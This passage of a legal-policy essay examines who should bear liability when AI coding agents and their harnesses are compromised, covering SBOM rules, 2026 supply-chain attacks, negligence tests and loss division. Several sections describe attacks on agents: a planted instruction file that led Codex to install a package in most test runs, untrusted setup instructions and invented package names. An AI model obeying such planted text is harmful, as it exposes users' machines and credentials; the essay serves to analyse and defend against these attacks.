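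Individual programmes can still require detailed SBOMs. Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025) warned companies hoping to work on Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system, to prepare lists covering the whole supply chain. The firmest American rule applies to medical devices. Since March 2023, a company seeking clearance or approval for a new device that can connect to the internet has had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an SBOM covering its commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software. This rule doesn't cover coding agents, but a company that built an agent into an insulin pump would have to list the agent's components.

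The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will cover commercial harnesses directly. Annex I requires manufacturers to draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format that includes at least the top-level dependencies. Under Recital 77 they needn't publish it, but it becomes part of the product's technical documentation, which the authorities can ask to see. A manufacturer that shares its SBOM must tell users where to find it.

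The usual argument for secrecy, that a public list would help attackers find products containing a vulnerable library, makes some sense for the software inside a lock or a router, which is hard to take apart. It makes less sense for a harness on npm, since anyone can download the package and read its declared dependencies. Without a public list, businesses can still require an SBOM in their contracts, but a freelancer who pays $20 a month doesn't have the bargaining power to do so.

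The Act also requires less detail than CISA asks for. CISA wants the list to cover every component, including the components of other components, while a manufacturer in the EU could stop at the ones it chose itself. European Commission staff contributed to CISA's document, but it includes a disclaimer that it does not interpret EU law. The Commission could later require more detail, because it has the power to set the format and contents of SBOMs.

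| Rule or guidance | Who has to provide an SBOM | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal purchasing | Suppliers whose contracts require it | No government-wide requirement |
| US medical device law | Makers of new internet-connected devices | In force |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers, for the authorities | Applies from 11 December 2027 |
| CISA's minimum elements | Nobody | Voluntary |

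In both the EU and the United States, the maker of an ordinary coding agent therefore has no general legal duty today to list its components. Even after December 2027, the EU duty will fall on manufacturers but not on open-source stewards, so a project like the free version of LiteLLM could still have no list.

### The 2026 attacks as a test

An SBOM for Cline 2.3.0 would probably have missed the attack. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* compared the release with the previous one and found that only package.json, the package's settings file, had changed. A new line in it made npm install OpenClaw as a separate program. OpenClaw wasn't a component of Cline, so a tool that lists Cline's dependencies would probably have left it out. CISA's guidance allows an SBOM to include configuration files but doesn't require it, and an entry with the name and fingerprint of package.json wouldn't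 show what the new line did.

A fingerprint for the whole package wouldn't have helped either, because version 2.3.0 was new and Cline's maintainers had never made a genuine copy to compare it with. A missing SBOM might have been a clue if Cline had normally published one, but the release was also missing its provenance attestation, which was a similar clue, and npm accepted it anyway.

An inventory of the developer's whole machine would have been more useful. It would have included OpenClaw as a new program and shown which laptops had Cline 2.3.0, the only affected version that GitLab lists. A company with an IT department may well have such an inventory, but most lone developers don't.

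LiteLLM's March releases are the best case for SBOMs. The two malicious versions had their own version numbers, and the main difficulty was finding out who had installed them. Without SBOMs to check, users had to search for the versions themselves. LiteLLM's instructions for a single machine were to check the installed version with Python. For companies, LiteLLM passed on a volunteer's two scripts, which searched the logs of each automated build job on GitHub or GitLab for the version numbers. By default, the scripts covered only builds between 08:00 and 12:44 UTC. PyPI served the malicious versions until about 13:10, so a company that ran a script unaltered that day could have missed up to 26 minutes of infected builds.

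With an SBOM for every build, the company could have searched for both version numbers in a few minutes. But the lists would have had to include indirect dependencies, because a harness maker that met only the EU's minimum could have listed an agent framework and left out the copy of LiteLLM that came with it. The company would have needed lists for its test builds and its developers' laptops as well as for the products it sold.

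A list could shorten the time thieves have to use stolen credentials, but it wouldn't have prevented the theft. The malicious code took credentials soon after it ran, and nobody could search for the affected versions until somebody had identified them. Trivy wouldn't have been on the list, because it ran only during the build.

In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker controlled the build. If LiteLLM's pipeline had generated an SBOM for version 1.107.0, the SBOM would have contained the malicious file's fingerprint and carried a valid signature. Once the warning was out, users could have found the affected version by searching for its number. Checking the fingerprint would only have confirmed that they had the file LiteLLM published, which was the malicious one.

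After the March attack, LiteLLM compared 20 earlier Python packages and 20 container images with the source code they were supposed to come from, and published the start of each one's fingerprint. This was more useful than an ingredient list because it helped users who needed to go back to an older version find one they could trust.

#### The same name and number

The tampered Claude Code extension would have passed any check of names and versions. According to OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026), the attacker added 66 lines to the start of one file, extension.js, and left the rest of the package alone. Anthropic's own program inside the extension was genuine, so a user could have checked it against Anthropic's signed list of checksums and found nothing wrong.

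A fingerprint of the whole extension would have revealed the change only if the user compared it with one from Anthropic or Open VSX. If the editor had computed the fingerprint from the file it received and added it to its own inventory, the entry would have looked normal. Cursor published fingerprints for the malicious Mac and Windows packages in its notice, so companies could search for them, but by then the marketplace had stopped serving the extension.

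Fingerprints would also have helped settle who was to blame. OpenSourceMalware at first wrongly reported that the malicious copy had come from Open VSX, and wondered whether somebody had compromised the Anthropic employee who owned the listing there. If Anthropic had published a fingerprint for each extension, anybody could have compared it with the copies on both marketplaces within minutes, and the employee might have escaped suspicion.

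### Lists that are wrong and lists that go unread

The test so far assumes that an SBOM is accurate. Yu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Correctness of Metadata-Based SBOM Generation*, ran four popular generators on 7,876 open-source projects and found that their outputs differed and that all four left out dependencies. The generators mostly read the files in which a project declares its dependencies, and each handles those files differently. Yu and colleagues also showed that an attacker could write such a file so that the generators missed a malicious package.

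One of the four SBOM generators was Trivy, which also scans for flaws. Companies that used the compromised version in March to produce their SBOMs would have exposed their credentials. The tool that makes SBOMs needs as much protection as any other part of a build, but this isn't an argument against SBOMs.

The errors matter because other programs rely on the lists. Benedetti, Cofano and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of SBOM Generators on Vulnerability Assessment in Python*, fed SBOMs to tools that search for known vulnerabilities. They then wrote a generator that works out dependencies the way Python's own installer does. Compared with the best existing tools, it raised average precision (the share of what it listed that was correct) and recall (the share of what was there that it found) by 60%, and cut false alarms tenfold. Neither score can exceed 100%, so the existing tools must have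 averaged below about 63% on each. Newer versions of those tools may well have improved.

Python projects often don't state which version of a package they need. If a project's dependency file asks for "litellm" without a version number, a list generator that reads only that file has to omit the package, record the version as unknown or guess. This matters because the projects exposed to the March attack were the ones that hadn't fixed a version. A list made after installation can record what the installer fetched. CISA's new field for when the author made the list at least lets a reader tell whether it was made before or after installation.

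Many projects have no ingredient list. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) reports an earlier check of 30 projects in high-performance and quantum computing. None published an SBOM, and two published signed releases. Commercial harnesses may do better, and research projects are small and often short of staff, but companies also build on projects like these.

Shan's main experiment tested whether AI assistants would read the lists if they existed. Each trial gave an assistant a copy of one of six research projects and asked it to install the software. Some copies came with an SBOM, a signed release, an attestation or a statement of the project's official channels. Others came with all four, with a signature or attestation from the wrong person, or with none. The assistants opened at least one of these signals in nine of 1,920 trials (0.5%) and never ran a command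 to verify one. Most of those nine trials involved a single project. The model that opened these signals most often cost about $0.10 a trial, while the most capable model cost $1.00 and opened none.

The software these assistants installed was genuine, so they did nothing dangerous, and Shan hadn't told them to be suspicious. The test also used research software installed from its source code, which isn't how most people get packages. But an assistant that ignores a forged signature in a harmless test will probably ignore one in a real attack. Shan concludes that the harness has to do the checking, because neither the model nor a step requiring approval for each command did it. That seems right, because comparing two fingerprints takes no judgement, and a harness could do it before every installation, whatever the model does.

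### What an agent needs listed beyond its code

Two users can run identical copies of a harness and have agents that behave quite differently, because a language model makes the decisions and takes instructions from text. Some of that text is the harness maker's built-in prompt. The user adds skills and connects tool servers, which are programs or online services that give the agent new abilities. A coding agent may also read instruction files in a project's folders. An ordinary SBOM covers the code and usually little else.

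Government work on ingredient lists for AI began with the model. CISA argued in 2023 that models and their data belong in SBOMs because AI is software, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) quotes this argument. CycloneDX has had fields for machine-learning models since 2023 and SPDX since 2024. India's cybersecurity agency includes AI in its guidelines on bills of materials. Germany's BSI and its G7 partners set out the general idea in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the detailed version followed in May 2026.

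That version, by the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), groups its elements into seven clusters, covering the list itself, the AI system as a whole, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure it runs on, its security measures and its performance. The models cluster includes each model's name, version, producer, training methods and a fingerprint of its files. The guidance is voluntary. The EU's AI Act has parallel duties that will be binding once they apply, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). Ordinary coding agents probably aren't subject to the strictest of these duties because they aren't high-risk.

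This arrangement suits a hospital that buys a system to read X-rays better than it suits a developer with a coding agent, because the hospital wants to know which patients' images the model learned from, while the developer is more likely to be harmed through a skill. The table compares the parts of an agent with the G7's elements.

| Part of the agent | Where it fits in the G7's elements | Main difficulty |
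|---|---|---|
| Harness code and its libraries | System components and infrastructure software | The same errors as in any SBOM |
| Model | A cluster of its own | Customers of an online model can't compute its fingerprint |
| Built-in prompt | No element of its own | The maker may want to keep it secret |
| Skills | No element of their own, though "other software tools and components" could cover them | Harmful instructions can be plain text |
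| Tool servers | External services and data flows | A remote server can change while nothing changes on the user's machine |
| Instruction files | No element | The agent may load them long after installation |

The maker could publish a fingerprint of a built-in prompt without publishing the text. A user could then confirm that nobody had altered the prompt on the way, but not whether the original was good. CISA's guidance already lets authors withhold information as long as they say so.

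Skills are probably the easiest gap to close. Bhardwaj proposes an "Agent Skill Bill of Materials", which the SkillFortify scanner writes in CycloneDX format so companies can load it into software they already use. Bhardwaj compared seven approaches to securing skills and found that only SkillFortify produced a full bill of materials, while another tool produced a partial one. When Koi Security exposed the malicious skills on OpenClaw's marketplace, a company with such a list could have searched it for them by name. A fingerprint of each skill would also have shown whether it had changed since the company approved it.

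Tool servers are harder because most use the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to tools. It has each server describe the inputs and outputs of its tools, but not what the server itself can do. Bhardwaj points out that a server offering to search files could also run any command, and the protocol provides no way to detect this. A tool called MCPShield stores a fingerprint of each server's configuration and detects later changes. This protects against somebody editing the settings on the user's machine, but not against the owner of an online server, or an intruder, changing what the server does with the data.

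The G7 group considered adding the agent's level of autonomy but decided against it, partly because countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety rules. This is a pity, because the element would help to assess the impact of a compromise, as the group itself recognised. Suppose two companies run the same harness with the same model. One makes its agent ask before every command, on a machine with no stored passwords, and the other lets its agent work unsupervised with access to its customer database. Their SBOMs could be identical, but a backdoor would do far more harm at the second company. The maker couldn't supply this information because the deployer chooses these settings, so the deployer would have to add them to its own inventory.

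#### A record of what the agent loads

A list made before installation doesn't cover instruction files. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes a text file in a Downloads folder that contained instructions meant to make OpenAI's Codex install a malicious package. The security company Forever Security published the case on 22 October. No SBOM for Codex could have included that file, because OpenAI neither wrote nor shipped it.

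A harness could instead keep a running record of each skill, instruction file and tool server description it loads, noting the name, the source, the time and a fingerprint. The entries would take up very little space, and a fingerprint doesn't reveal what a confidential file contains. After a loss, the record could help show whether the agent had followed a stranger's instructions or somebody had tampered with the harness. Whether the user has a claim against the maker would often depend on which of these happened.

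The G7 group doesn't ask for such a record, and the Cyber Resilience Act's SBOM rule doesn't require one. The Act does require products, where relevant, to record internal activity such as access to data, and to let users switch this recording off. A regulator might read that requirement as covering the files an agent loads.

The record would be least reliable when a backdoor is to blame, because a tampered harness could write whatever the attacker wanted. A separate program would have to keep the record, or at least a copy that the harness couldn't change. Cursor avoided the same problem in October by telling victims to search their machines for the attacker's login key, which didn't depend on what the extension reported.

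## Who could have prevented the harm most cheaply?

Users of the Claude Code extension could have compared its fingerprint with that of the Open VSX copy before every installation, or Cursor's marketplace could have made the comparison once for all of them. In most of the 2026 attacks, several parties could have prevented the harm, but some would have needed much more effort than others. Much of the disagreement about who should be held responsible is about how the law should treat that difference.

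The Yale law professor Guido Calabresi gave the best-known answer. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) argue that efficiency favours putting the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, whom lawyers call the cheapest cost avoider. The aim is to minimise the total cost of accidents and precautions, so some accidents aren't worth preventing. Calabresi and Melamed also accept that a society may depart from the efficient answer for reasons of justice or to help poorer people.

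The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy came close to this idea. In a passage quoted by Tidelift, an open-source support company, it placed responsibility on those "most capable of taking action to prevent bad outcomes". But the most capable party can't always prevent harm most cheaply. For example, Microsoft could review every extension by hand, at enormous expense.

### The Learned Hand test

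Courts more often ask whether one particular party was careless, and American lawyers have a formula for this from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), in which a barge sank in New York Harbor. Workers from two other companies had secured the barge's lines badly, and it drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours and nobody noticed the leak.

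Judge Learned Hand wrote that the barge owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident, the size of the loss and the burden of preventing the accident. If the burden is smaller than the probability multiplied by the loss, a party that skips the precaution is careless. The court decided that the owner should have had someone on board during working hours.

The Hand test judges each party separately, so it can find several of them careless. *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972), the Spanish translation of a Yale Law Journal article, shows how this can waste money. If an injurer can prevent a $100 accident for $5 and the victim can prevent it for $50, the test finds both careless when neither acts. Under the old rule that a careless victim recovers nothing, the injurer may do nothing and rely on the victim to spend the $50, which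 is $45 more than necessary.

### A worked example

Suppose a marketplace is deciding whether to check that a popular coding agent's extension has the same fingerprint as the original publisher's copy before serving it. Almost every figure in this example is an assumption.

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Users who receive a tampered release | 5,000 | Cursor's upper limit for the October attack |
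| Loss per user | $2,000 | Assumed, mostly time spent replacing credentials |
| Chance of a tampered release in a given year | 2% | Assumed |
| Cost of the marketplace's check | $100,000 a year | Assumed |
| Cost of one check by one user | $20 | Assumed, about 15 minutes' work |
| Checks each user would need | 50 a year | Assumed, about one a week |
| Attacks that either check would stop | All of them | Assumed, and generous |

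One tampered release would cost users $10 million. At a 2% chance a year, the expected loss is $200,000 a year, so the marketplace should spend $100,000 on the check. If the users did the checking instead, they would spend $5 million a year in total, or $1,000 each to avoid an expected loss of $40.

If the chance is only 0.5%, the expected loss falls to $50,000 and the marketplace's check fails the test too. The marketplace wouldn't be negligent for skipping it, and the users would bear any loss. Under strict liability, the marketplace would have to pay them, but it still wouldn't have a financial reason to add the check.

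The check may still be worth making at a 0.5% risk. Calabresi and Hirschoff point out that a court should spread the cost of a precaution over all the accidents it prevents, so a $100 device that prevents ten equal accidents costs $10 for each. A marketplace can run the same check on every extension. If five popular extensions each carry a 0.5% risk of a $10 million loss, the total expected loss is $250,000, which is enough to justify the check. The $2,000 figure also leaves out harm to outsiders whose data is on users' machines. Even with one extension and a 0.5% risk, the check is worth making if the loss is more than $4,000 per user.

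### Cline, LiteLLM and their customers

A fingerprint check would not have stopped the Cline or LiteLLM releases. In Cline's case, the cheapest precaution was probably for the maintainers to revoke the old publishing token. If that would have taken an hour and cost $100, and each of the 4,000 downloads cost someone $50 to clean up, the loss was $200,000. Revoking the token was then worthwhile if the chance of a theft was more than one in 2,000. npm could also have stopped the release, perhaps at a low cost per package, so the Hand test might find both npm and the maintainers careless.

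LiteLLM's publisher also had cheap precautions available in March. *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, an analysis by the security vendor Xygeni, says the build ran the Trivy scanner without locking it to a specific version. Locking it by fingerprint takes about one line of configuration. The company FutureSearch notes in its analysis of the attack that trusted publishing is free. In October, LiteLLM needed only to revoke a key that it already knew had leaked.

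Projects that depended on LiteLLM could have protected their users in March by limiting which versions they accepted. Of the 2,337 packages that depended on it, 209 specified an exact safe version and 74 excluded the new series. A company can also pin versions for its builds with a lock file, but FutureSearch warns that this doesn't protect people who install a library the company publishes. For them, the developer of an agent framework that accepted any new LiteLLM release may have been the one who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, although a strict limit would also have kept out security fixes.

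Deployers had the most control over how much a thief could do with a stolen credential. Suppose a recruiting company holds data on 40,000 people, a breach would cause each of them $100 of harm, and restricting access to the data would cost $50,000 a year. A breach would then do $4 million of harm, so the restrictions are worth having if the chance of a serious break-in exceeds 1.25% a year. That chance covers break-ins by any route, including a backdoored agent.

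*Carroll Towing* offers a way to combine these answers. The court let the barge owner recover all of the damage from the collision, which the owner could not have prevented, but only two-thirds of the damage from the sinking. A court could likewise hold LiteLLM's publisher responsible for the theft of a credential, and make a deployer share the further loss if that one credential gave access to a whole database.

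### Dividing the loss

How fault is divided matters more to victims under proportionate liability, where each party owes only its own share, than under joint liability. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of joint liability, in which a victim who is 1% at fault for a $100,000 loss can collect the remaining $99,000 from a defendant who is also only 1% at fault.

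Suppose people lose $1 million because a company's agent contained a malicious library. A jury puts 80% of the fault on the library's publisher, which has only $100,000, and 20% on the company, which can pay any amount. The last row assumes that the jury also assigns 60% to the thief, whom nobody can find, and splits the rest between the publisher and the company in the same 80:20 ratio.

| Rule | Publisher pays | Company pays | Victims' uncovered loss |
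|---|---|---|---|
| Joint liability | $100,000 | $900,000 | None |
| Proportionate liability | $100,000 | $200,000 | $700,000 |
| Proportionate liability with a share for the thief | $100,000 | $80,000 | $820,000 |

Some states apply joint liability only to a defendant with more than half of the fault. That wouldn't help the plaintiff here, because the defendant with most of the fault is the one without money. A jury might also assign part of the fault to the thief. Texas, for example, lets a defendant ask for this even when the criminal is unknown.

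Juries may also blame victims too much. Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 Americans accounts of harm involving generative AI and asked them to divide the fault. About 36% assigned some to the AI system. When these participants learned that an AI system can't legally be at fault, they moved its share to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where they had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted. The study tested unintentional harms, and jurors may think differently about a backdoor planted by a thief, but a user who clicked "install" would still be easy to blame.

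Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. Study participants who saw how each rule would change the payments rarely changed their findings, which suggests that juries wouldn't change theirs to avoid the rule. Colorado's 2026 AI law instead divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, though only in certain discrimination cases.

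#### Recourse, and parties who can't pay

Joint liability is harsh on a company that can't recover money from its suppliers. In the example, the company pays $700,000 more than its share, and the publisher has no money left to reimburse it. A cap on the supplier's liability can have the same effect even when the supplier is rich. In *Carroll Towing*, shipping law limited what the tug's owner had to pay, and the court acknowledged that the other company might therefore be unable to recover its full contribution. A deployer is in much the same position if its vendor's contract caps damages at a year's fees.

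A publisher with little money also has less reason to take care. One with $100,000 can't lose more than that in court. If it faces a 2% risk each year of causing a $10 million loss, its expected loss is at most $2,000 a year. It would save money by skipping a precaution that costs $5,000 a year and prevents $200,000 in expected losses. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on agents that act through people's online accounts, suggests making providers of high-risk agents carry insurance or post a bond. That could work for companies, but it would drive out most hobbyists.

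*Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) argues that donated code should carry tort liability, as tainted food does, and compares it with donated blood. Choi thinks it impractical to make commercial vendors inspect every open-source package they use. This argument has some merit, since a volunteer can revoke a token in a minute, while a vendor would struggle to find out that the token exists. But the comparison with blood can also support the opposite conclusion. Calabresi and Hirschoff cite a 1972 study of hepatitis from transfusions that favoured strict liability for hospitals and blood banks, which resemble software vendors and registries more than they resemble volunteers.

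Calabresi and Melamed offer a better way to deal with a party who could have prevented the harm most cheaply but can't pay. When the law can't tell who that party is, they would put the cost on whoever can most easily persuade that party to act. A company that sells a harness can pay a maintainer to adopt trusted publishing, or do the work itself. Its users would find it very hard to organise to do the same.

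### Knowing beforehand

The cheapest precaution is easier to identify after an attack than before it. Cursor needed only to remove one more credential from the records it shared with Fireworks, but before the attack that credential was one of many things that might have gone wrong. A fair estimate of the cost of prevention includes finding and fixing all of them.

The $100 estimate for Cline has the same weakness. If the maintainers had needed a $5,000 audit to find their old tokens, the audit would have been worth paying for only if the chance of a theft exceeded 2.5%.

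Learned Hand warned in an earlier case that judges could hardly put numbers on these factors. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises the economist Mario Rizzo's argument that courts can't reliably identify which party could have avoided the harm more cheaply, and should prefer strict liability because it is more certain. The parties may know even less than the court. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), nobody in an AI supply chain has a complete picture of how the system works.

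*Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) models an accident that either of two strangers can prevent. Each knows the cost of their own precaution but not the other's, and if the accident happens, a court makes the one with the cheaper precaution pay for the loss. Each can therefore hope that the other will act, or will turn out to have had the cheaper precaution. If costs are spread evenly between zero and the full loss, each acts only when their own precaution costs less than 38% of the loss, and neither acts 38% of the time. The best cut-off for both to use is 50%, at which neither would act 25% of the time.

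The proposed remedy is a fine for skipping the precaution, whether or not an accident follows. A party can't avoid the fine by counting on someone else to act. The model also supports assigning the precaution to one party in advance if its costs are usually lower. For instance, if costs are evenly spread, a party whose precaution never costs more than half the loss should always take it.

Lawmakers could assign each control separately, requiring marketplaces to compare fingerprints, publishers to revoke leaked credentials within a day, and deployers to restrict what their agents can reach. *Delegation Rights* proposes a similar division for its own subject, making platforms responsible for careless login security and account holders responsible mostly for deliberate misuse. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of who controls each layer of an AI system, so that whoever controls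 the layer that failed could be held liable. In October, such a register would have listed Cursor as the controller of the marketplace cache before anyone began arguing about Anthropic's account.

This reply has problems. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa assume an ideal regulator and acknowledge that they ignore the risk of industry capture. They also assume that one party's care is enough, but software usually needs several precautions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when several parties can reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability will invest too little. Rules written in advance also go out of date. LiteLLM's October release would have satisfied a rule that required only a valid attestation.

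For these reasons negligence law should probably remain as a backstop, covering careless acts that no rule anticipated.

### The missing numbers

The most useful missing figure is how often attackers tamper with a given tool. Attackers compromised three well-known AI tools in 2026. If there are 30 comparable tools, the rate is 10% a year, and the marketplace's check in the worked example is clearly worthwhile. If there are 600, the rate is 0.5%, and the check is worthwhile only if it protects several extensions at once. Only one of the three cases involved a swapped copy on a marketplace, so the rate for that kind of attack is even less certain.

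Registries could help by counting affected machines as well as downloads. Ten days after the October attack, Neely (2026) wrote in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* that nobody knew how many systems had installed the malicious version. Insurers and affected companies could report how many hours the clean-up took and how often thieves used the stolen credentials.

Researchers would also need to know which precautions each victim had taken. DFRLab notes that a liability system has to connect a vendor's conduct to the harm while allowing for what users did, such as whether they installed patches. A study could compare the losses of companies that had pinned LiteLLM to a specific version with those of similar companies that had not. Without that comparison, a court can't easily tell how much of a loss the publisher could have prevented by acting differently.

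Better data is unlikely to change the answer for individual users. At $20 each, weekly checks by all 5,000 users would be worth the cost only if the chance of a tampered release reached 50% a year.

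## When the agent itself chooses what to install

Few people will spend $20 a week checking an extension by hand, and a developer who tells a coding agent to set up a project may never learn which packages it installed. Negligence and product liability law developed around people who choose things for themselves. When an agent installs a malicious package, the agent's maker can argue that the user gave the instruction, and the user can reply that they never chose the package. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on these arguments, and the answer depends partly on how agents choose packages.

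### How agents choose

Shan found that coding assistants almost never look at evidence of where software came from, even when the harness asks for approval before each command. They opened a signature, component list or similar evidence in three of the 960 trials with approval requests and six of the 960 without, too few to show whether the requests make assistants more careful. Shan deposited the analysis plan eight days before the first trial, so the analysis wasn't chosen to fit the results.

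A script granted all 4,498 requests for approval, so the audit doesn't show which ones a person would have refused. It does show that being asked doesn't make an assistant check. The audit had no human comparison group, and people may be no better.

Shan's assistants were installing genuine software, whereas *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) tested what agents do when a project's setup instructions would lead them to a dangerous package. Bagmar and Saraf ran nine combinations of harness and model through twelve scenarios, asking each agent to set up a project without mentioning security. The agents usually caught obvious misspellings of well-known package names. They did worse with plausible variations on a name, and most failed to notice when the instructions told them to fetch a package from an untrusted source.

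The harness mattered as much as the model. In one scenario with an untrusted source, the same model caught the attack in all 10 runs through one harness but in only 9 of 30 through another. In a similar scenario, the second harness did better. None of the four harnesses had a built-in automatic check. Bagmar and Saraf added a fixed check of names, sources and versions before installation, which closed most of the gap. One agent that had installed a lookalike package could explain, when asked, which checks it had skipped.

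An agent can install a malicious package even when nobody has misled it. Language models occasionally name packages that don't exist, and an attacker who registers such a name can wait for agents to install it. Spracklen and colleagues found in 2025 that at least 5.2% of the packages suggested by commercial models, and 21.7% of those suggested by open-source models, did not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports rates of 3.6% to 5.0% for this year's models. The model with the lowest rate still invented 605 different names over 39,969 prompts. People had already registered some of the invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

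Other developers can spread such a mistake without noticing it. According to an article reposted on longform.social, a researcher named Eriksen found an invented package name in agent skills that had reached 237 code repositories. Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could, and downloads began immediately. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported in August that researchers had found a similar weakness on 120 web domains, whose guidance files for AI systems contained references that nobody had claimed. In such cases, the skill's author or the website's owner has also been careless, and a person who copied the same command would have received the same package.

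### A planted instruction file

Development teams use instruction files to tell agents about their coding conventions, and many harnesses read whichever one they find in the folder they open. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reports that a malicious instruction file aimed at OpenAI's Codex was found in a customer's Downloads folder, and that nobody knew how it got there. Websites can save files to that folder without asking, so the user may have made no mistake. Forever Security's software stopped Codex before it could install the package named in the file.

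Forever Security then tested the file. Codex carried out the instructions in more than 90% of attempts, according to *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026). Most of the tests used a harmless stand-in for the malware. Claude Code was harder to fool, but a different attack written for it worked about half the time. Because the two rates come from different attacks, they are a poor basis for ranking the products. Forever Security also sells protection against such attacks, which gives it a reason to emphasise them.

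Codex follows instruction files only in folders it trusts, but it trusts the Downloads folder once the user has worked there. About half of Forever Security's customers run a coding agent in that folder. The planted file also made Codex change computer-wide settings, so the harm could continue in unrelated projects.

### Whose act it was

Suppose two developers each lose $10,000 because their agents installed the same malicious package. One had approved every command, while the other had told the agent to work without asking.

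The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every American state except New York has adopted, covers "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing each step. These programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing. The drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool and generally held whoever uses it responsible for the results. They also foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law that judges often follow, also treats programs as tools of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways nobody anticipated.

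The hands-off developer therefore can't escape a registry's terms merely because the agent accepted them. The United Nations trade law commission adopted a similar rule in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a country enacts it. Under the model law, however, the other party can't rely on a system's action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. An attacker who sets a trap for agents knows that the user doesn't expect it.

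These rules determine only who is bound by a contract, so treating the installation as the user's act doesn't prevent the user from suing the harness maker for carelessness. Similarly, a carmaker may have to pay for a crash caused by failed brakes even though someone else was driving.

It matters more when somebody else is suing the user. If the malicious package exposes a client's data, neither developer can avoid the client's claim by blaming the agent. Air Canada made a similar argument after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares, suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected it in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

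Legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that using an AI agent in place of a person should not lower the standard of care. On that view, the client could ask what a careful employee would have noticed. A careful employee would probably have spotted a badly misspelled package name, but not a backdoor in a release with the right name from the right source. The cautious developer also had a chance to spot the misspelling, so approving the command could make that developer's position worse.

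A user whose agent installs malware could cite Amazon's case against Perplexity to argue that an agent's act can be its maker's act too, although that dispute concerns unauthorised access, not malware. Perplexity's Comet browser has an agent that can shop through a customer's Amazon account, and Perplexity argued that the agent acted for the customer, with the customer's permission. In March 2026 a federal judge, Maxine Chesney, found that Amazon was likely to show that Perplexity had entered the accounts without Amazon's authorisation, and ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of them. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. California's ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy also applies to companies that developed the system, so a harness maker there couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent chose a bad installation on its own.

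### Is a harness that trusts the file defective?

NVIDIA's security researchers note that Codex treats instruction files as trusted "by design". Forever Security thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, and compares the agent to a browser that displays a phishing page. Neither point would be much of a defence in court, because someone suing over a defective design is objecting to what the maker intended. The browser comparison doesn't entirely help makers either, since major browsers now warn users about known phishing pages.

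Many American courts ask whether the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design. For packages, the fixed check that Bagmar and Saraf tested is a good candidate. They also told the models to watch for security problems, but this helped only with the kind of problem the prompt named. For instruction files, a harness could ask the user again whenever a file appears or changes in a trusted folder, or it could refuse to trust the Downloads folder. Makers would object that developers change these files constantly and that people who see too many prompts stop reading them. That is a fair objection to asking every time, but not to excluding the Downloads folder, which websites can write to.

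If one company supplies the model and another the harness, the harness maker is usually the more natural defendant, because the same model behaved very differently in different harnesses. The lab bears more responsibility for invented package names, since those come from the model, though the harness could still help by refusing newly registered packages.

The maker can reply that the cautious developer approved the installation, but the developer approved only what the prompt showed. They had a fair chance to refuse if it showed a misspelled name, but not if it showed the right name and left out the source. The number of prompts matters too, because a prompt that people approve out of habit is a weak warning. Shan's trials with approval averaged almost five requests each, so a person setting up six projects in a day would answer about 28. American courts generally don't let a warning excuse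 a design that the maker could reasonably have made safer.

The hands-off developer took a bigger risk, perhaps knowingly. In the tools Bagmar and Saraf tested, one option that turns off approval is called "yolo", short for "you only live once". If a jury found this developer 30% at fault, the developer would recover $7,000 of the $10,000, assuming the claim survived the contract's cap on damages and the economic loss rule. In many states, a developer more than half at fault would recover nothing.

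The user's share of responsibility should be smaller if the maker promotes autonomous running as safe. The same applies if the maker replaces the user's approval with its own check, as Anthropic does in Claude Code's automatic mode, because the maker has then taken over the job of approving actions. Juries may still blame the user. Nguyen and colleagues found that people who couldn't assign fault to an AI system often shifted it to the user or the victim, and a user who had turned off the approval prompts would be easy to blame.

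### Is a text file a product?

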